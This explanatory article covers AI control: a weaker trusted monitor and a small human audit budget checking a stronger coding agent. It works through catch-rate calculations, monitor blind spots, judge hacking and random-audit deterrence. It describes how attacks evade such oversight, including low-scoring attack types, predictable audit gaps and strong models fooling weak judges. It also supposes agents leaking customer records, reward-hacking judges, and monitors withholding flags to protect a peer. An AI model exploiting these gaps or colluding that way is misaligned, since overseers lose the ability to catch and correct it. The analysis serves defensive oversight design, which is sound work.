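# When a weaker monitor misses a stronger AI's attack: testing the arrangement and assigning responsibility

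## How a weaker monitor and a few human reviews are used to check a stronger model

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks, such as editing files or running programs, with little human approval. AI companies use them in their own research and software work, and some of these companies now plan for the possibility that an agent will act against them. One safeguard is a weaker but more trusted AI model that reviews the agent's actions and passes the most suspicious ones to people. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan that includes such a monitor. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, reported that the plan treats agents as possible rogue insiders, much as a security department treats an employee who might be stealing. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a different design, with several automated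 stages before any human response. When such a safeguard lets a harmful action through, people have to find out why and establish who is responsible.

### A coding agent and its checker

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to work on its own software. The agent takes 100,000 actions a day, such as opening files, changing code, running tests, installing packages and moving data between machines. A weaker model reads each action and scores how suspicious it is. A small team of people then reads the few highest-scoring actions, starting at the top, and decides whether to let each one stand, undo it or halt the agent.

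The coding agent is the untrusted model, meaning the stronger AI model whose actions people check because it might be pursuing harmful ends. Calling it untrusted is only a precaution, and the company may have no evidence against it. An attack is a harmful action by the untrusted model that the arrangement is meant to stop. The weaker model is the trusted monitor, which the company thinks is unlikely to work against its developer. This trust is about the monitor's aims rather than its skill, so a trusted monitor can still score actions badly.

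Two settings determine how much of the day's work a person reviews. The threshold is the suspicion score above which an action goes to review, and the audit budget is the number or share of actions that people have time to review. If the company fixes the threshold, the number of actions sent to review varies from day to day, and on some days it will be more than the team can read. If the company fixes the budget instead, as in the running example, the threshold moves to the score of the last action the team reads that day. The same attack, with the same middling score, might then reach a reviewer on a quiet Sunday but go unread on a Monday when the agent does a lot of odd-looking but harmless work. The number of attacks a given budget can catch therefore depends on more than the monitor's quality.

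A false alarm is a harmless action that the monitor flags by scoring it above the threshold. A miss is an attack that the arrangement as a whole fails to stop. A miss is the monitor's error only if the monitor gave the attack a low score. An attack that the monitor flags can still be missed because the budget runs out before anyone reviews it, or because the reviewer mistakes it for ordinary work or recognizes it only after the damage is done.

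*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that most flagged events in Google DeepMind's analysis of a million coding tasks showed no adversarial intent. Often the agent had misread its task or gone too far in trying to finish it. An agent that deletes the wrong database through a misunderstanding has still done real harm, and the company may want a reviewer to see it, so these flags are not necessarily false alarms. The company has to decide beforehand whether the arrangement is also meant to stop such accidents, because its counts of attacks, misses and false alarms will depend on that decision.

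### Why the checker is the weaker model

People alone cannot do the checking, because an agent acts faster than a team can read and constant approving dulls attention. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asks users before it runs a command or changes a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. The company describes an approval fatigue in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. The 93% does not prove inattention, since most of the requests presumably deserve approval. Still, someone who approves requests that often has little reason to read the next one carefully, so a company that wants careful reviews has to request fewer of them.

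A machine has to read everything, which costs money. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites Anthropic's experience with classifiers that check model outputs in real time, which could add over 20% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic later cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and keeping the expensive analysis for the small share it flagged. The running example uses the same arrangement, with human review in place of the expensive analysis. At 100,000 actions a day, whether the company can score all of them or only a sample depends on the price of scoring each one.

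A better reason than cost for using a weaker monitor is probably that it is more independent of the agent. The company checks the agent because it might be pursuing harmful ends. If it is, a copy of the agent set to score its actions may be pursuing the same ends and may pass an attack as harmless. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, raised a similar worry about AI supervisors in general, telling Axios in remarks carried by the Miami Herald that if a monitor holds back its flags to protect a peer, the whole system of oversight fails. A weaker model is less likely to share the stronger model's aims, and less able to carry out a hidden plan if it has one. But a weaker model from the same company may have learned from much the same data, or even from the stronger model's outputs, which would make the two less independent than their difference in strength suggests.

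To detect misuse, Anthropic has also made the opposite choice and had Claude models assess their own conversations (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and the model returns a brief verdict on whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, with a priority score for human review. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which may itself be wrong. But the method takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the conversation and adds only a few words, and it improves as the models improve.

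A strong model that checks itself can therefore compete on cost and skill with a weak model that checks it. But Zhang and colleagues were looking for misuse by the people who talk to Claude, whereas in the running example the model itself may be the wrongdoer. The company doesn't trust the model, so it can't rely on the model's verdict on its own actions.

The company has more reason to trust the weaker model, but that model also understands less. A strong model can write code that the weaker monitor cannot follow, and the monitor may then give a harmful change the same score as one that is merely clever. Human reviews make up for some of this, but only among the actions that the monitor has already ranked as most suspicious.

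### Whose choices shape the result

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, often spread over several people and organisations, in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks require it. The paper separates a task layer, where the AI system and its users do the work, from an oversight layer, where other people watch over that work with the help of technology. In the running example, the agent and the engineers who give it tasks belong to the task layer. The reviewers, the monitor and the audit budget belong to the oversight layer, with the monitor as supporting technology. On this definition, a company that installs a monitor has given its overseers a tool but still needs them.

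Seven parties have a hand in whether an attack gets through.

| Party | What it contributes to the result |
|---|---|
| The untrusted model | The actions, including any attack |
| The trusted monitor | The score of each action |
| The monitor's developer | What the monitor learned to look for, how much of the agent's work it receives, and what its users know of its weak points |
| The human reviewer | A judgement on each action read, and how soon it comes |
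| Whoever sets the threshold and the audit budget | How many actions people read, and how suspicious an action must be before they read it |
| The red team, meaning the people or models assigned to attack the arrangement in order to measure it | How hard the tests were, and how accurately the results describe the arrangement in daily use |
| The managers who approve deployment | Whether the agent starts work at all, on which tasks and with what access |

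One person or company may hold several of these roles. A company that watches its own agent is the deployer, the organisation that puts the untrusted model to work and chooses the monitor, the threshold and the audit budget. It may also have developed the monitor. If it bought the monitor from a vendor, possibly nobody on its staff knows what the monitor was trained on. Sharing a role can also cause problems. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they wrote down who did what and found a risk that responsibility would become unclear between two formally appointed overseers.

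After a miss, people can easily overlook whoever set the budget, because that choice isn't visible in any single action. The choice may not have been about safety. Srikumar and Nguyen write that engineering budgets, rather than risk, currently drive decisions on what to monitor, and compare this to a hospital that picks which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors.

Approval is easier to trace. At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026), although a decision to deploy an agent on a company's own systems may not go through such a body. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. The Act's high-risk obligations have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest, and an internal coding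 agent may not count as high-risk.

### What caused the miss, who is to blame, and who must answer

After a monitor misses an attack, people will ask whose failure it was. That question combines three others: what caused the miss, who is to blame for it, and who must answer for it and repair it.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a ship's captain, which Karin Boxer discusses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, to show how many things the word "responsible" can mean. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of the voyage, and the ship sank with everyone aboard. He maintained that exceptional winter storms were responsible for the loss, but a court found him criminally responsible for his negligence. His claim about the storms could have been true, since, as Boxer points out, forces of nature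 can be causes, as can omissions and standing conditions. But nobody can blame a storm, and naming it as a cause leaves open whether the captain was also at fault. In the running example, a low score or a small audit budget can be a cause in this sense. Showing that the monitor's score contributed to a miss therefore doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame.

People can also cause harm without being to blame for it. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), R. A. Duff imagines a visitor who knocks over a Ming vase because a child running down the hall shoved him into it. The visitor's stumble is part of the cause, but he is not to blame.

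Duff uses the example of a damaged car to distinguish having to answer for something from being to blame for it. You come home and find that a driver has run into your parked car. You would not blame the driver straight away, but you would expect an explanation, and you could fairly criticise a driver who shrugged and walked off. The explanation might clear the driver if a small boy ran into the road or the steering failed in a well-kept car, but not if the driver swerved to spare a snail or had neglected the maintenance for years. The driver owes an explanation in every case. For Duff, this duty to answer comes first and creates a presumption of blame, which a good enough explanation defeats.

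Duff's driver caused the damage, whereas a company whose agent leaks its customers' data has failed to prevent it, so the company's duty to answer needs another ground, most likely its role. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, observes that a ship's captain is responsible for getting everyone safely to their destination, not just for trying, and that a company's managers are likewise responsible for more than their efforts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend a duty to answer regardless of fault, arguing that whoever set the agent's terms had an earlier chance to take precautions.

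Suppose one of the coding agent's 100,000 actions sends a file of customer records to an outside address. The monitor gives the action a middling score. The reviewers start with the highest scores and use up the day's budget before they reach it, and a customer discovers the leak a week later. Two months earlier, the head of engineering had halved the audit budget to save a small sum, despite a written warning from the red team. The head of engineering has since left the company, and a successor started the day before the customer called.

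The miss has several causes, including the agent's action, the monitor's score, and a human review budget too small to cover actions with that score. Most of the blame falls on the former head of engineering, who knew of the risk and could easily have avoided it. The successor did nothing wrong but still has to explain the leak to customers on the company's behalf, arrange any compensation it owes them, and fix the arrangement.

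Suppose instead that the red team had tested the smaller budget carefully and found it sufficient. The same action, score and budget caused the miss, and the company still owes its customers an explanation, but there may be nobody to blame. Or suppose that the action did reach a reviewer, who recognised it as an attack but had no authority to halt the agent. The reviewer is very close to the miss in the chain of events, but the blame would belong to whoever designed the role. Gaube and colleagues warn against such roles, which make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

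## Calculate what the monitor can catch within the audit budget

The head of engineering who halved the audit budget could have worked out beforehand roughly how many more attacks would get through. The calculation takes three numbers: how many actions the agent takes in a day, how many of those actions people can review, and how well the monitor's scores separate attacks from harmless actions. The company can count the first two, but the third is harder to measure and can change whenever the company upgrades the agent.

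### Two overlapping sets of scores

Signal detection theory is the branch of statistics for problems like this one, where someone has to pick out a signal from a background that sometimes resembles it. Psychologists use it in perception experiments, and it also fits jobs such as airport security. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that the theory treats a screener's evidence that a suitcase holds a forbidden item as a single number. Suitcases with a forbidden item produce higher numbers on average, but the process is noisy, so the numbers for the two kinds of suitcase overlap. The screener sets a cut-off and reports every suitcase whose number is above it.

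In the running example, the suspicion score is the evidence and the threshold is the cut-off. Attacks score higher than harmless actions on average, but some harmless actions outscore some attacks, so no threshold separates the two perfectly.

The usual measure of separation is d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"), the distance between the average attack score and the average harmless score, in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the monitor might as well assign scores at random. The simplest version of the theory assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. On that assumption, *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* gives a standard formula for d′ in terms of the catch rate and the false alarm rate, which rearranges to:

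catch rate = Φ(d′ + Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−2.33) is about 1%. Φ⁻¹ converts a share back to x.

To derive the formula, we scale the scores so that harmless actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and attacks have a mean of d′. At a threshold t, the monitor flags a share Φ(−t) of harmless actions, which is the false alarm rate, so t = −Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate). The monitor also flags a share Φ(d′ − t) of attacks, and substituting for t gives the formula.

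A lower threshold raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* describes the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which joins all the possible pairs of these rates. At one end the monitor flags everything and both rates are 100%, and at the other it flags nothing and both are zero. A company can move along the curve by changing the threshold, but it needs a monitor with a larger d′ to reach a higher curve.

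Two human searchers with identical ability can also have different hit rates because one says "yes" more readily, which is why *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* uses d′ to compare them. A vendor's statement that its monitor catches 90% of attacks therefore means little without the false alarm rate that goes with it. A monitor with a d′ of 2 has to flag 24% of harmless actions to catch 90% of attacks, which would be almost 24,000 false alarms a day in the running example.

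### The budget sets the false alarm rate

Suppose that 10 of the day's 100,000 actions are attacks and that the team can read 1,000 actions. At most 10 of the reviews can go to attacks, so at least 990 go to harmless actions, and the false alarm rate is between 0.99% and 1%. With only 100 reviews, it is between 0.09% and 0.1%. When attacks are this rare, the false alarm rate is roughly the audit budget divided by the number of actions, so the company can estimate it without knowing how many attacks there are, if any.

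For a monitor with a d′ of 2 and a budget of 1,000 reviews, Φ⁻¹(1%) is −2.33, adding 2 gives −0.33, and Φ(−0.33) gives a catch rate of about 37%. With 100 reviews, Φ⁻¹(0.1%) is −3.09, adding 2 gives −1.09, and the catch rate is about 14%. With a d′ of 3, the catch rates are about 75% for 1,000 reviews and 46% for 100.

| Separation (d′) | Reviews a day | False alarm rate | Catch rate | Share of reviewed actions that are attacks |
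|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1% | 37% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.1% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1% | 75% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 100 | 0.1% | 46% | 4.6% |

These are the monitor's catch rates. The end-to-end catch rate will be lower, because reviewers make errors of their own.

The catch rate falls more slowly than the budget. At a d′ of 2, cutting reviews from 200 to 100 lowers the catch rate from 19% to 14%. At ten attacks a day, the company would miss about one more attack every two days. How much that matters depends on what the attacks do. A better monitor can help more than a much larger review team. In the table, a monitor with a d′ of 3 catches more attacks with 100 reviews than a monitor with a d′ of 2 catches with 1,000.

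A company can estimate d′ from a test in which it knows which actions are attacks. If a monitor catches 64% of the test attacks while flagging 5% of harmless actions, its d′ is about 2. With 100 reviews a day, the company can handle false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless actions, and at that rate the same monitor catches about 14% of attacks. Reporting the 64% to management would therefore overstate what the monitor can catch within the audit budget.

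That last figure assumes that the bell curves keep their shape far out in the tail, where a small error in the assumption makes a large difference to the answer. The company can avoid this assumption by using its many ordinary actions to find the score that only the top 0.1% of them exceed, then counting how many test attacks score higher. It still needs enough test attacks, and they have to resemble the attacks that the agent would actually make.

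### What an average accuracy score leaves out

With 1,000 reviews and a d′ of 2, reviewers read about 270 actions for every attack they see because of the base-rate problem. The monitor's flag rate is 37 times as high for attacks as for harmless actions, but harmless actions outnumber attacks by about 10,000 to 1, so nearly everything it flags is harmless.

Accuracy is also a poor measure when attacks are rare, because a monitor that never flagged anything would correctly classify about 99.99% of the day's actions. Researchers therefore often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless action. Under the equal-width assumption, a d′ of 2 gives an AUC of about 92%, and a d′ of 3 gives about 98%.

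A monitor with an AUC of 92% is good for some purposes, but AUC averages the detection rate over every possible false alarm rate, including rates at which the team would have to read half of everything the agent does. The company with 100 reviews can use the monitor only at the lowest false alarm rates. An attack that scores higher than 99% of the day's harmless actions still has about 1,000 of them ahead of it in the queue, so nobody will read it.

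Two monitors with the same AUC can also catch very different shares of attacks within the same audit budget. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* notes that the assumption of equal spread often fails in experiments with people, whose internal evidence tends to vary more when the target is present. A monitor's attack scores may likewise vary more than its harmless scores, with some attacks blatant and others close to ordinary work. If three monitors all have an AUC of 92%, but their attack scores are 0.7, 1 and 1.5 times as spread out as their harmless scores, then with 100 reviews they catch about 3%, 14% and 36% of attacks, respectively. The wide spread helps here because the most blatant attacks reach the top of the queue.

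What a monitor can catch also depends on the kind of attack. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested models as judges of research agents and found that the judges' reliability depended on the type of failure. Several frontier models detected structural errors in tool calls fairly easily, but had much more trouble noticing when the evidence didn't support a claim. The best judge scored 54.5% when judging the agents' tool use and 47.5% when judging their final reports.

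A single d′ can hide differences between kinds of attack. Suppose half of the attacks are easy for the monitor to detect, with a d′ of 3, and half are hard, with a d′ of 1. With 100 reviews, the monitor catches 46% of the easy attacks and 2% of the hard ones. The average is 24%, but an agent that made only hard attacks would almost always get through. To know its exposure, a company should calculate a separate catch rate for each kind of attack it worries about.

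### Ten attempts at 14% each

A monitor with a 13.8% catch rate is more likely to catch an agent that has to attack many times. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that the monitor flags none of them is 0.862¹⁰, or about 23%, so the chance that it flags at least one is about 77%.

The 77% is the relevant figure when one catch ends the campaign. If a reviewer recognises a single attack, the company can halt the agent, search its earlier work and undo what it finds. This helps most when the agent needs many successes to do serious harm, such as when it is gradually spoiling a research project. But even if the ten attempts come one after another, and reviewers read each flagged action before the next attempt, on average nearly five attacks succeed before the agent is caught or runs out of attempts.

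The 77% is of little use when a single successful attack is irreversible. Once customer records have gone to an outside address, the company can't recall them, and catching the agent on its next attempt doesn't help those customers. The company needs to stop every attempt, and its chance of doing so falls with each additional one. To have a 90% chance of stopping all ten, the monitor would have to catch about 99% of attacks. With 100 reviews a day, that requires a d′ of about 5.4, far higher than the monitors in the table have.

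The attempts may not be independent either. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) studies answers that must pass several automatic checks. It treats the chance that a checker accepts a wrong answer as varying from one answer to the next. Some wrong answers fall in a blind spot, and the checker passes them nearly every time. Repeating the check, or adding checkers with the same blind spot, catches few of these answers.

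The same reasoning applies to an agent that makes one kind of attack repeatedly. Suppose the monitor flags 69% of attempts of the kinds it can recognise and none of the others, and that one campaign in five uses a kind it can recognise. The average catch rate is still about 14%, but the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts drops from 77% to 20%, because the monitor flags nothing in four campaigns out of five. Timing can have a similar effect, since ten attempts on the same busy Monday all face the same raised threshold.

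There is some evidence that asking the same checker again adds little. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models check mathematical proofs step by step. Taking the majority of several quick verdicts from one model, gpt-oss-20B, was not meaningfully better than taking a single verdict. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from about 60 to 71 out of 100. They suggest that checking a proof is a sequential task, so rushed judgements can't replace longer reasoning. Errors shared between the verdicts would also explain why the majority vote didn't help.

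*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* concludes that a checker must be tested on the errors of the particular model it will check, because a checker that does very well on errors from elsewhere may still pass the ones that model tends to make. The company in the running example therefore needs to use the d′ for its own agent and monitor together in the formula.

### When the agent gets stronger and the monitor doesn't

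A company may upgrade its agent several times while keeping the same monitor. Most of the evidence on how this affects the monitor comes from studies of models as judges, which measure how well one model can tell whether another's answer is right, and from research on scalable oversight, which covers more generally how people or weaker models can supervise stronger ones.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested the effect by having each of 15 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, judge answers from all 15 without seeing the correct solution. The questions came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As the model that wrote the answers got stronger, the judges rejected fewer of its wrong answers. In mathematics, one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from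 the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern held for nearly all the judges and in all three subjects.

Zhou and colleagues looked at the wrong answers to find out why. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other easy-to-see errors. Strong models tended to make one mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looked sound. A harmful code change from a strong agent could be hard to spot for the same reason.

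Part of the fall from 68% to 17% may come from a change in the judges' threshold rather than in d′, since they also became slightly more willing to accept the strong models' correct answers. But this is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Even if the false alarm rate had dropped from 10% to 1%, a larger change than Zhou and colleagues describe, d′ would still have fallen from about 1.7 to 1.4.

A moderately better monitor may not make up for the loss. When the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o improved results only slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B did, because both missed most of the errors.

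Pandit and colleagues tested harder material, 200 proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps by hand, and 29 models tried to find the mistakes. The weaker models marked nearly every step as correct. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 caught about 14% of the wrong steps and falsely flagged about 2% of the correct ones. Under the equal-width assumption, its d′ is about 1.0, compared with about 2.4 for GPT-5. If the same values held for the running example, 100 reviews would catch 2% of attacks with GPT-4.1 as the monitor and 24% with GPT-5. They may not hold, because checking steps in a proof is a different task from checking a coding agent's actions.

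The study also found that when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own proofs, they generally judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. If checking is easier than solving, a monitor may not have to be as strong as the agent it checks, though how much weaker it can be is still unknown.

Weaker judges can be too harsh as well as too generous. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each judge's own answers to grade other models, and found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark a stronger model's correct answer as an error. Judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. When a company has a fixed audit budget, both kinds of error make it less likely to audit an attack. A low suspicion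 score moves the attack down the queue, and high scores for good work that the monitor doesn't understand put that work ahead of it.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often oversight succeeds when the overseer is much weaker than the model it oversees. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight, and rated them with the Elo system from chess. In chess, a player rated 400 points higher can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent. They estimated that, with a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, where a judge who guesses is right half the time, and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games.

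These rates are estimated from fitted curves rather than observed. They are for a chain of overseers, in which each model oversees a somewhat stronger one, and the number of links is chosen to give the best chance of success. The choices included a single link, so a lone monitor would do no better on the same assumptions.

The decline can be faster if the stronger model learns from the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its reward. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, while the judge stayed the same. As training went on, the judge's verdicts became less accurate, and the model earned higher rewards while getting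 fewer answers right. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge. Training puts no such pressure on a coding agent if it doesn't use the monitor's scores, which is a good reason for a company to leave them out.

The gap itself may not be to blame. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, ran similar training with 12 pairings of much smaller models. How deeply the model came to fool its judge correlated more strongly with the judge's initial skill (−0.69) than with the gap between the two (−0.30). With only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. In all but one pairing, the judge was at least as large as the model it judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about a monitor much weaker than its agent. Both explanations favour choosing the more capable of two monitors that a company trusts equally.

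How much a monitor differs from the agent may sometimes matter more than how strong it is. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model's disagreement with another's answers to find errors. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a stronger checker was no better at this, and pairs of same-size models from different families did best. On TriviaQA, where models must recall the answer themselves, stronger checkers did better. A monitor from another developer might therefore make up for some of its weakness by having different blind spots from the agent, though probably not where it lacks the knowledge to follow what the agent is doing.

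Another option is to add a critic to help the weak judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired five judges with stronger models on programming and logic problems and added a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. In three pairings, judges endorsed wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. In the running example, a critic good enough to help may be a model that the company trusts no more than the agent.

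Nearly all the models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer monitors will have higher scores, but the agents have improved too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Most of the experiments also concern honest mistakes, which may be a poor guide to attacks. An attack could be easier to notice than a gap in a proof, since sending customer records to an outside address looks odd whoever does it. But it could be harder to notice, because an agent that intends harm has a reason to make its actions look ordinary. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but a company can't use a mathematics benchmark to estimate its own monitor's d′.

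The company can calculate how much a loss of separation (d′) would lower the catch rate. Suppose it can review 100 actions a day and its monitor has a d′ of 3, then it switches to a stronger agent and d′ falls to 2. The catch rate drops from 46% to 14%, even though the monitor and the budget are unchanged. To get back to 46% with the same monitor, the team would have to review about 1,800 actions a day.

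## Choose what people review and allow for what they overlook

The company could use some of its reviews for actions other than the highest-scoring ones, and a reviewer can read an attack and let it pass. Both affect how many attacks the arrangement stops.

### Three uses for 200 more reviews

Take the company with 100 reviews and 10 attacks a day, and a monitor with a d′ of 2. The monitor flags 14% of attacks, so about nine a day go unflagged. The company now hires enough people to read another 200 actions a day.

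If the team reads the next 200 actions in order of score, the catch rate rises from 14% to 23%, which is almost one more attack a day. As long as the scores are reasonably accurate, no other use of the reviews catches as many attacks. But if one kind of attack always gets low scores, the team will never read an example of it, and the company's records will look the same as if such attacks never happened.

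Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged actions gives every kind of attack a small chance of reaching a reviewer. With about nine attacks among 100,000 actions a day, reviewers who check 200 at random each day find one every 56 days on average. By then about 500 attacks have gone through unflagged. Finding one may still be worthwhile, because the company can search its logs for similar actions and improve the monitor.

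Random review alone is a poor way to estimate how many attacks the monitor misses. After a year, the team will have read 73,000 random actions and found perhaps seven attacks. The 95% confidence interval around that count corresponds to between 4 and 20 unflagged attacks a day, so the monitor could be catching anywhere from about 7% to 26% of attacks. Even if the team finds no attacks in two months, or 12,000 random reviews, there could still be as many as 25 unflagged attacks a day. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every attack they read.

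A compromise is to sample at random from the actions just below the threshold. If the team uses the 200 reviews on a random fifth of the next 1,000 actions in the ranking, it finds about one more attack every two days. That is roughly half of what it would find by reading in strict order. The reviews cover a much wider range of scores, though still not the lowest ones.

Planted test cases are harmless imitations of attacks that the company mixes in with the agent's real actions. Planting them doesn't stop real attacks, but it lets the company measure how often attacks are missed, because it knows the right answer for each case. Testing the monitor this way uses no reviews. To test the reviewers, the company could put five planted cases a day into the original queue of 100. After a month it would have 150 results, and if reviewers had overlooked 30% of them, the confidence interval would run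 from about 23% to 38%. The planted cases would displace the five lowest-ranked real actions each day, so about one flagged attack a month would go unreviewed.

As with any test, the company can't be sure that the planted cases resemble the attacks its own agent would make.

| Use of 200 extra reviews a day | Real attacks found | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| The next-highest scores | Almost one a day | How many of the actions the monitor ranks highly are attacks |
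| A random sample of unflagged actions | About one every two months | Whether the monitor overlooks a whole kind of attack and, very roughly, how many attacks it lets through |
| Planted test cases | None | What share of imitation attacks the reviewers recognise |

Most reviews should therefore go to the highest-scoring cases, with a few planted cases every day and a small random sample to find anything unexpected.

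### Would random audits deter a model?

Tax offices and customs officers audit at random partly to discourage people from breaking the rules. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to look. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a simple version in which an offender gains g from a violation and incurs a penalty p if an inspector looks. If the chance of an inspection is y, the expected payoff from offending is g − yp, so offending is worthwhile whenever y is less than g/p.

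With 200 random reviews among 100,000 actions, y is 0.2%, so the penalty must exceed 500 times the gain. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows for an inspector who looks but fails to catch the offender. If reviewers overlook 30% of the attacks they read, the penalty must exceed about 700 times the gain.

Predictable inspections deter much less. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air quality monitors run only one day in three or one day in six, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data and found that air quality was significantly worse on days when the one-in-six monitors were off. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) concluded that this kind of monitoring had led to underreported pollution. According to Oil & Gas Watch, the office found soot levels about 9% higher on the off days at one-in-three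 sites, but said this did not show malice at any particular site. A company that audits its agent only during office hours, or always skips the same type of action, similarly lets the agent predict which actions will go unchecked.

Inspections can also run out. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than days and an offender who can count the visits. Suppose the inspector has one inspection for a week, and the penalty equals the gain from a violation. The inspector's best plan is to inspect with a chance of 1 in 8 on the first day, 1 in 7 on the second if the inspection is still unused, and so on up to 1 in 3 on the sixth and certainty on the seventh. If the inspector can commit to this plan, the offender obeys while the inspection remains and violates freely once it has been used. A company can avoid this by deciding at random,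 separately for each action, whether to review it, so that the last action of the day is as likely to be reviewed as the first.

The commitment matters because inspections cost money. An inspector who never finds anything has a reason to stop looking, just as a manager has a reason to cut the random sample after a quiet year. Offending then becomes worthwhile again. In the standard equilibrium, the rate of offending depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards, so a heavier penalty doesn't lower it. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy their more successful peers, and found that heavy penalties did suppress crime. But the size of the penalty made no difference when inspectors were extremely rare, as they are in the running example.

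None of this carries over to an AI model unless the model, like the offender in the game, knows that random audits happen, has some idea how often, and chooses its actions by weighing their consequences. An agent that attacks out of a habit it picked up in training won't attack less because the odds of an audit have changed.

Above all, getting caught must leave the agent worse off by its own standards. A company can't fine a model, but it can halt or retrain it, which penalizes an agent only if its aims extend beyond the current task. The loss must also be hundreds of times larger than the gain. That is conceivable for an agent that makes many small attacks and needs months of further access. An agent has little to lose if it could achieve its aim with one irreversible attack before anyone halts it, or if it expects a newer version to replace it next week.

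A company therefore shouldn't count on deterrence when it estimates how many attacks will get through. Evidence of deterrence would also be partly bad news, because it would show that the agent attacks when it doesn't expect an audit.

### People overlook what they rarely see

A reviewer is also a detector, with their own threshold and d′. Of the 100 actions the team reads each day, between one and two are attacks. Psychologists have found that people miss far more targets when targets are this rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect.

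In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images held one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes two changes that could explain such results: people demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching sooner.

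Wolfe's group then tried seven remedies. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, forcing people to answer more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. Chen and Howe describe the only remedy that worked. Participants searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which held a target, without feedback. At intervals, they also searched ten bursts of 40 images, half of which held a target, and did get feedback. With the bursts, they missed rare targets no more often than common ones. But they raised more false alarms, so their d′ stayed about the same.

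Training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe's group found that newly trained airport screeners missed rare targets too. The bursts again lowered the screeners' threshold, and this time also raised their d′.

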